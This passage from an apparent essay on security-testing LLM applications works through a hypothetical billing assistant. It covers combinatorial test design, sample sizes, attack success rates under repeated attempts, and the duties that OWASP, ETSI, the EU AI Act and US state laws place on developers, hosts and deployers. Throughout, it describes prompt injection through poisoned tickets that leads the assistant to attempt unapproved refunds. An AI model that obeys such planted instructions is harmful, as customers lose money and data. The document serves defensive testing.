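| 8 | Graph | 3 | One, poisoned | MS MARCO | 512 | 100 | gpt-oss-120b |
| 9 | Graph | 5 | Two, one poisoned | HotpotQA | 768 | 100 | Llama 4 Scout |

The seven factors have 123 pairs of values, and each run contains 21 of them, so a small number of runs can cover every pair. Covering every triple takes at least 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs, and a tool may need a few more.

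NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, gives the size of an array as proportional to

$$v^t \log n$$

for *n* settings with *v* values each, where *t* is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. Extra settings are therefore cheap, while extra values are expensive. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a nine-run array for a system with only four settings, so Pereira's three additional factors cost nothing. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports a case in which 33 tests covered all triples and 522 covered all six-way combinations, out of 17 billion possible configurations. That is the number of combinations of 34 on–off switches.

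A failed run doesn't show which settings caused the failure. Run 3 is the only run that combines keyword search with a top-k of 5, and also the only one that combines HotpotQA with gpt-oss-120b, so if it fails, either pair could be the cause. The tester has to repeat the run, changing one setting at a time, until the failure goes away.

### How many settings does a failure need?

A pairwise array is efficient only if most failures depend on no more than two particular values. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have found 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. More than 70 percent of failures in an early web browser and server needed one or two conditions, and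 none needed more than six. Testing all pairs did worse on spacecraft planning software, finding only about half of the bugs in two of the components.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, it has held in thousands of failure reports, with no more than six variables involved. But the reports can include only failures that somebody noticed and explained. The medical study excluded 233 of its 342 recalls for lack of detail, and a failure that needs eight conditions is probably more likely than most to be excluded for that reason.

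Kuhn and colleagues also attach the conditions that settings should have a small set of distinct values and that failures shouldn't depend on complex sequences of events. Acme's application meets neither condition, because a system prompt can have any wording and the approval rule disappeared only after the sixth exchange of a session. Testers can cover sequences with a variant of the method that tries events in different orders. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) used this variant in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* to reorder the options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found many robustness problems with relatively few tests. However, a list of answer options is a simple kind of sequence, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is obsolete.

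*TestifAI* (2026) states that the method assumes most deep learning failures involve only a few factors. The evidence from language models is mixed.

Two settings can interact strongly. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a security experiment that varied the system and user prompts independently and measured recall, the share of genuine cases that the model detects. With neutral prompts, Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 52.8 percent. Security wording raised it to 67.4 percent when added only to the user prompt and to 98.5 percent when added only to the system prompt, but recall was 85.7 percent with both. A pairwise array includes that combination, whereas someone who tested each change alone would have approved both and ended up with lower recall than the system prompt wording gave by itself.

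Three-way effects are harder to estimate. In Pereira's regression, the interaction between retriever and top-k averaged 0.056 in size, while the three-way interaction of those two with the question set averaged 0.134. Noise inflates these averages, as the section on retrieval explained. If the three-way effect is real, a test of retriever and top-k on one set of documents could miss it. Acme should therefore include the kind of question and document as a factor in its array, although neither is a configuration setting.

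Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tool use and self-reflection. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a statistical model that added up the components' separate effects predicted the scores better than one with pairwise interactions. Liu also reports a tentative three-way effect. Structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.217, and reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. That is 0.126 above the 0.145 expected if the two losses had added up. The same calculation on Liu's repetition with ten random seeds gives a surplus of only 0.045, so the first figure was probably in large part luck. These scores measure answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

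*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of covering arrays. It gave four models questions about images, with damage to the image, the wording or both. Each question had 400 versions that combined image and wording damage, varying four factors, the type and strength of each kind of damage. Two Qwen models failed at least one combined version of 26 to 29 percent of the questions they answered correctly under every change applied alone.

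Wan and Wang then asked how many of those vulnerable questions a tester would find with 25 tests per question:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The array did better than random choice but worse than both methods that used some knowledge of where failures occur. The factors here were properties of the input, and the models were small, so the percentages won't apply to Acme. The ranking of the methods might, which is a good reason to keep records of past failures. A pairwise array seems best for finding gross faults that nobody expected. Acme should add by hand any three-way combination it has reason to suspect.

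### How many requests it takes to meet a fault

The failures Kuhn studied mostly recurred whenever the same conditions were met. A language model's output can vary between runs, and a server fault may affect only some requests, so one run of a configuration is weak evidence of whether it works.

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of requests. If requests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, a tester needs

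$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the misrouting fault that Anthropic described, that means 373 requests at the initial rate of 0.8 percent and 18 at the peak of 16 percent. It means 1,663 requests at Amazon's peak of 0.18 percent and around 750,000 at Google's rate.

Sticky routing breaks the assumption of independence. If every message in a session goes to the same server, a session counts as one draw, however long it is. A tester who sends 370 messages in 37 sessions of ten has a 26 percent chance of reaching a faulty server, rather than the 95 percent chance that 370 independent messages would give. Acme needs 373 separate sessions, preferably spread over several days, because the rate of a fault can change from hour to hour.

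A session may also reach the faulty server without showing the fault. If a misrouted request gives a visibly bad answer only a fifth of the time, the share to use in the formula is 0.008 × 0.2 = 0.0016, and the number of one-message sessions needed rises to 1,871. Longer sessions help a little, since each message is another chance to see the symptom. With ten messages each, 419 sessions would be enough, but they contain 4,190 messages in total.

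All of this assumes that a single bad answer reveals the fault, as a Thai word in an English reply does. A wrong answer to a hard question may not, because healthy servers also make mistakes. Suppose healthy servers get 5 percent of test questions wrong and faulty ones get 25 percent wrong. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 5 to 5.16 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, Acme would need about 300,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it began. At 16 percent misrouting, it would need fewer than 1,000 of each.

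### What zero failures prove

The same formula, solved for *p*, gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* independent runs without a failure. At 95 percent confidence it is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Zero failures in 27 runs still allow a true rate of 10.5 percent, and zero in 100 allow 3.0 percent. Three of the four combinations in Acme's worked example had no unapproved refund attempts in 100 runs. Each could still fail about 3 percent of the time, and at that rate somebody who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed.

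Passing all 27 runs of an array is even weaker evidence about any one configuration, because each configuration ran only once. The 10.5 percent limit applies to the average failure rate of the 27. One of them could fail half the time and still have an even chance of passing its single run. To get the same limit for each configuration, Acme would have to run each one 27 times, or 729 runs in total.

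The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3 percent of similar ones could still be vulnerable, so "may have solved" is about the strongest claim the result supports.

Acme also has to decide whether to repeat the same scenarios or write new ones. If it runs *k* scenarios *m* times each, the variance of the average failure rate is

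$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much scenarios differ from one another and $\sigma_w^2$ how much repeated runs of one scenario differ. For a fixed total *km*, more scenarios always give a better estimate of the average. Repeats are worth most when answers vary a lot between runs. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of the Qwen models without random sampling, about 90 percent failed again, and fewer than 1 percent of matching passes turned into failures. Acme's assistant runs at a higher temperature, so it needs more repeats than that, especially for an attack it already knows to be dangerous.

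### Attackers don't sample at random

These formulas describe an average over requests drawn from some source. An attacker looks for the maximum:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{x \in A} f(x)$$

If *f*(*x*) is the chance that input *x* causes a failure, *D* is what ordinary customers send, and *A* is everything an attacker could send, then random tests can bound the average of *f* over *D*. No number of them can bound the maximum of *f* over *A*, because the worst input may be one that a random sample would almost never include.

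Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. By the formula, a success rate above 0.05 percent is implausible for attempts like those. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

Testing with different attacks can give a very different result. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), selected existing attacks never succeeded against GPT-4o mini, while newly generated ones succeeded 45 percent of the time. The new cases also had different tasks and goals, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the failure of the original attacks was little evidence that others would fail.

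Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for recent models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, and VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface with its safeguards off. The last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

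| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

A single-attempt rate badly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, but the independence formula overstates it, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 90 percent of Acme's scenarios never fail and 10 percent fail half the time. The average single-attempt rate is 5 percent. Independence would predict about 40 percent after ten attempts, but the true figure is about 10 percent, because the attacker has broken nearly all the weak scenarios and can't break the rest. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk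 in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by giving each harmful request its own success rate. Acme should report results by scenario, since a customer's money is at risk in the weak 10 percent whatever the average is.

For Opus 4.6, the configuration affected the attack's success more than the number of attempts did. VentureBeat reports that the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. With the graphical interface, its success rate reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

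*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting how the attack success rate changes over all of them, because that curve differs between near-copies of one attack and attacks that adapt to each refusal. If Acme tries 50 wordings, it should rerun the most successful one in fresh sessions and report the success rate from those reruns, since the first result is partly luck.

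### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose Acme can afford 1,000 sessions. It should spend them in this order:

1. **The exact live configuration: 600 sessions.** Customers are using it now, and the results apply to it without any assumption about transfer. Acme could run 400 ordinary sessions, which would limit the failure rate to about 0.75 percent if none failed. It could spend another 100 searching for the best attack on every route, and 100 measuring that attack.
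2. **Planned changes: 300 sessions.** Two planned changes create three new configurations, one with each change alone and one with both. Each gets 100 sessions, with the same attacks as the live configuration.
3. **Settings known to interact: 100 sessions.** These might include the retriever, top-k and type of document, or the summariser and the model that acts on its summary. Acme can run a nine-configuration array 11 times, starting with any combination that failed in an earlier version.

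The last step can find only frequent faults. A configuration that passes all eleven runs could still fail 24 percent of the time, but a fault that appears half the time would almost certainly show up. This step comes last because customers may never use most of the configurations in the array.

If the budget shrinks, Acme should cut from the bottom of the list. With only 100 sessions, it should run them all on the live configuration, including its fallback models and the rest of the router's pool.

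## What standards and laws ask, and who is responsible for testing

So far, Acme has set its test budget using only its own judgement of the risk. Several standards and laws also cover the testing of AI systems, but few of them bind a company like Acme.

OWASP, the non-profit whose risk categories appeared in the study of GitHub advisories, has a new list of the ten most serious risks for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026). ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in 2025. NIST is still drafting the security guidelines described in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, and has had a separate Generative AI Profile since 2024. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the EU AI Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity. California, New York and Illinois have laws on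 companies that develop the most powerful models.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | What triggers a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list and testing guides | No | Anyone who builds or tests an AI application | A fix |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | No | Any organisation | No single event; it suggests regular checks |
| NIST's overlays | Not on private companies | Organisations that use or develop AI | Undecided for LLM applications |
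| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only through a contract or another law | Developers, operators and data custodians | A major update (recommended); any changed setting requires a threat review |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing in the article itself; elsewhere, a "substantial modification" |
| State frontier laws | Yes, California's now and the others from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | In California, a new or substantially modified model requires a new published report |

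### OWASP and NIST

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list of the top 10 security risks for LLM applications, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other entries, including hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. At least four of the ten depend more on how a team builds its application than on which model it picks.

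*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP mainly advises teams to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Acme can test those limits by replacing the model with a script that always does what the attacker wants. If the script requests an $80 refund with no recorded approval and the payment goes through, the application has failed. One run per case is enough for checks in ordinary code, because the script behaves the same way every time. The test can't show how often a real model would follow the attacker's instructions, or catch an answer that misleads a customer.

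OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based on incident counts. It explains that teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. The experiments and disclosures described earlier are better evidence of the risk than the ranking is.

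OWASP's AI Testing Guide, an incubator project, has separate chapters on testing the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. A team could work through all four and still miss a fault that involves more than one of these areas, such as an outage that sends an attack to a weaker fallback model. OWASP's *AI security testing* tells testers to learn about the deployment scenarios first and to retest the system after a fix. Acme also needs to retest after configuration changes that aren't fixes, because a change such as raising top-k can create a vulnerability.

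NIST's voluntary Generative AI Profile warns that results from laboratory tests may not carry over to real-world conditions, and that pre-deployment tests may not match the setting in which people use the system.

The overlays would be more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for LLM assistants, single agents, groups of agents, predictive AI and AI developers. The components they cover include model weights and configuration settings. Progress has been slow. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion draft from January, is an annotated outline for predictive AI, so it wouldn't cover Acme's chatbot. In October, NIST renamed the project after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST says companies will be able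 to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

A control in the existing catalogue already requires organisations to verify, after a system change, that the affected security controls still work. US federal agencies apply it to systems whose failure would do at least moderate harm. The control's wording does not exclude changes to top-k or a compaction threshold, so an overlay could list the AI settings that count as changes.

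### ETSI's standard

ETSI's text comes closest to what Acme needs. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Operators *shall* test a system before deploying it, with support from developers. Developers and operators *shall* re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so neither can rely entirely on someone else's published score. They *shall* also carry out threat modelling, a structured review of what could go wrong, whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Developers *should*, but are not required to, keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration, and treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests.

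A changed setting therefore requires a review but not necessarily a test. In the Acme example, a careful reviewer might have noticed that compaction could drop the $50 approval rule, but it would have been much harder to work out on paper that a higher top-k would trigger compaction sooner. Acme could have reviewed the update, decided it wasn't "major" (a term ETSI doesn't define), and released the fault while following the standard.

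ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, and an operator as anyone who deploys or maintains one. Acme wrote its own prompt and connected its own tools, so it is probably both. It can't leave the developer's duties to the company that trained the model.

The standard is not a law. National standards bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026, but the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for it. It may spread through contracts instead, because ETSI tells companies to investigate their outside providers and recommends checking that those providers follow the standard.

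### The EU AI Act

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants and some built into medical devices. A billing assistant probably isn't one. If Acme changed its assistant's purpose so that it also screened job applicants, Acme could become the "provider" of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

The article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It applies to the system, so a good result for the weights alone wouldn't satisfy it. But it doesn't prescribe a maximum attack success rate, a particular test or a schedule for repeating it.

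The Act's list of attacks doesn't clearly cover a poisoned ticket in a search index, because "data poisoning" there means tampering with training data and the ticket never changes the weights. The ticket probably falls under a more general clause, which requires a system to be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its outputs or use. Providers should also take account of the underlying computing infrastructure as appropriate, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*. That infrastructure could include a shared cache or a faulty router.

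Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in both Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Because the Act regulates these systems and models separately, a developer's compliance with Article 55 doesn't settle whether a system built on its model complies with Article 15. In *Article 15*, the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS gives unofficial advice on what evidence a company might keep, including robustness test reports, penetration tests and an alert system for unusual behaviour.

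#### When the rules apply

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly due to late technical standards. Systems for listed uses such as recruitment now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. The previous deadline for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

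A system put on the market before its compliance date is covered by the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a new top-k or a cheaper summariser counts as a significant design change, and a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to call every change minor.

Once the Act covers a system, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider could therefore assess a range of settings at the start, such as any top-k from 5 to 20, and later change settings within that range without a new assessment, which is sensible if the provider actually tests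 the range. A host that replaces the model without notice could still take the system outside what was assessed.

Providers will also have to watch how their systems perform after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments keep this duty but replace a planned mandatory template with guidance due by 2 September 2027.

Acme may already have a more general duty under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires companies that handle personal data to have a process for regularly testing their security measures, as appropriate to the risk. Customers' invoices usually contain personal data, so testing whether one customer can read another's invoices is an obvious part of that process, regardless of the AI Act's rules on billing assistants.

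### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

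None of these laws requires Acme to test its assistant, because Acme hasn't trained a frontier model. The harms they address are also much larger than a stranger reading a customer's invoice. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The laws may still cover part of a developer's own configuration. If a developer relies on an output filter to keep a catastrophic risk low, its assessment has to cover the filter as well as the weights. The laws are less clear about what happens if the developer later loosens the filter without changing the weights. California lets each large developer explain how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. An auditor in Illinois could ask about a loosened filter, but would audit the developer, not its customers'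 prompts or search settings.

### What system cards disclose

A *system card* is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Some 2026 system cards separate results by product surface, meaning the kind of product or interface people use to access the model.

VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card. At 200 attempts, safeguards lowered the attack's success rate on the graphical interface by 21.5 points. Success rates on that interface and in the restricted coding environment differed by at least 57.1 points, so an average of the two would have been of little use to anyone deploying on either.

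This is far more helpful than a single score because it specifies the surface, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. But Acme's assistant is neither a coding agent nor a program that clicks through windows. Acme also needs to know whether the safeguards come with the API it rents or only with Anthropic's own products. If not with the API, the results without safeguards are more relevant.

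A model's results can depend heavily on the choice of test. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios, but some attacks succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different attacks, tasks and surfaces. Acme cannot predict from either result what would happen with its own prompt, ticket archive and refund tool.

A developer can't test every customer's settings, but it can publish the settings it used in its own tests in enough detail for a customer to repeat them. It would need to list the system prompt, tool descriptions, reasoning effort and safeguard versions, much like the manifest described earlier. Developers can fairly object that publishing filter thresholds would help attackers, but they could give those to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

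### Developer, host or deployer?

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties among foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who build a model into a product) and deployers. A cloud host that rents out another company's model doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, though it may choose the quantisation, the chat template and the fallback rules.

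The best argument for making the developer responsible is that only the developer can retrain a closed model, and one improvement then reaches every application that uses it. Acme can't retrain a rented model that keeps following instructions in poisoned tickets. But the developer has never seen Acme's tickets and doesn't know who is entitled to a refund.

The argument for making the *host* responsible for testing is that customers can't see what happens on its servers. In the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 misrouting fault, a customer would have needed hundreds of sessions to have a good chance of encountering it, and could not have traced its cause. Anthropic was both developer and host, but the argument applies equally to a cloud company serving someone else's weights. A host can test its servers continuously and repair them for all its customers. But it usually can't judge whether an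 answer about refunds is right, and privacy rules may stop it from reading the conversation.

The argument for making the *deployer* responsible is that it controls the consequences. Acme chose which records the assistant may read and what it may do. Acme is also the only company that can run the whole application, and it can cap a refund at $50 however badly the model behaves. But a rule that made deployers responsible for everything would give hosts little reason to disclose their settings. It would also leave protection up to customers, including those without security staff, as ServiceNow's response to the agent attack did.

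I think the deployer has to run the final test, because nobody else has all the parts in one place. But whoever controlled the setting that caused a fault should be responsible for it. A company that buys a finished assistant controls almost none of the settings, so its vendor should run the tests and share the results. ETSI's rule that operators test with developers' support is a reasonable start, though it doesn't specify how much support developers must give.

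### What each company has to tell the others

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires some of this support. Under Article 25(4), the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Once this requirement applies, a supplier that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

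It is less clear which suppliers the article covers. Suppose Acme builds a recruitment system on a model rented through a cloud host. Its contract is with the host, and the model's developer may not know that Acme exists. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, observes that the article seems to require a separate agreement with each supplier, and argues instead for a chain in which Acme would ask the host and the host would ask the developer. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it knew about such a use and had accepted it.

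The chain is more practical. An agent may call a search engine while it is running, and the search company can hardly sign an agreement with every business whose agent does so. But a chain fails if one company in it has no right to the information it is supposed to pass on, and Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely does not address suppliers further up. Acme could be legally required to test its system without having any legal claim on the developer of the model inside it. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported the series but are not responsible for its contents. A narrow duty would suit large suppliers, so regulators should examine that part closely.

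Schnurr also lists what suppliers might share to help a provider meet Article 15, including average performance, how performance varies between contexts, known triggers of failure, testing procedures, vulnerabilities and patches. I would add the exact settings used in the supplier's tests, since without them Acme can't tell whether a different result comes from its own configuration. The table applies this to Acme.

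| From | To | Information | What it lets the recipient do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Host and deployer | Attack results, with the settings, safeguards and number of attempts | Repeat the test under their own settings |
| Developer | Host and deployer | Notice of a new version, with early access | Compare the versions before customers meet the new one |
| Host | Deployer | Quantisation, chat template, fallback rules and cache sharing | Attack every route that a customer could reach |
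| Host | Deployer | The model behind each answer, and server logs for failed tests | Trace a failure to a route or server |
| Deployer | Host and developer | The failed request, its full context and the time | Reproduce the fault |

Acme can request logs when it investigates a failure, but it won't know to ask about a new model or serving setting. The host therefore has to tell Acme about these changes without being asked, preferably early enough for Acme to run its tests. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, but only recommends that they share their test findings.

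Logs may be the hardest item to get. Schnurr points out that a company using a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs, and that cloud customers may get only part of what they need. A host has good reasons to withhold raw logs, since they could reveal other customers' data or its own trade secrets, but it could release only the entries for Acme's test accounts. In return, Acme can send the host complete transcripts of failed tests if the customers and invoices in them are invented.
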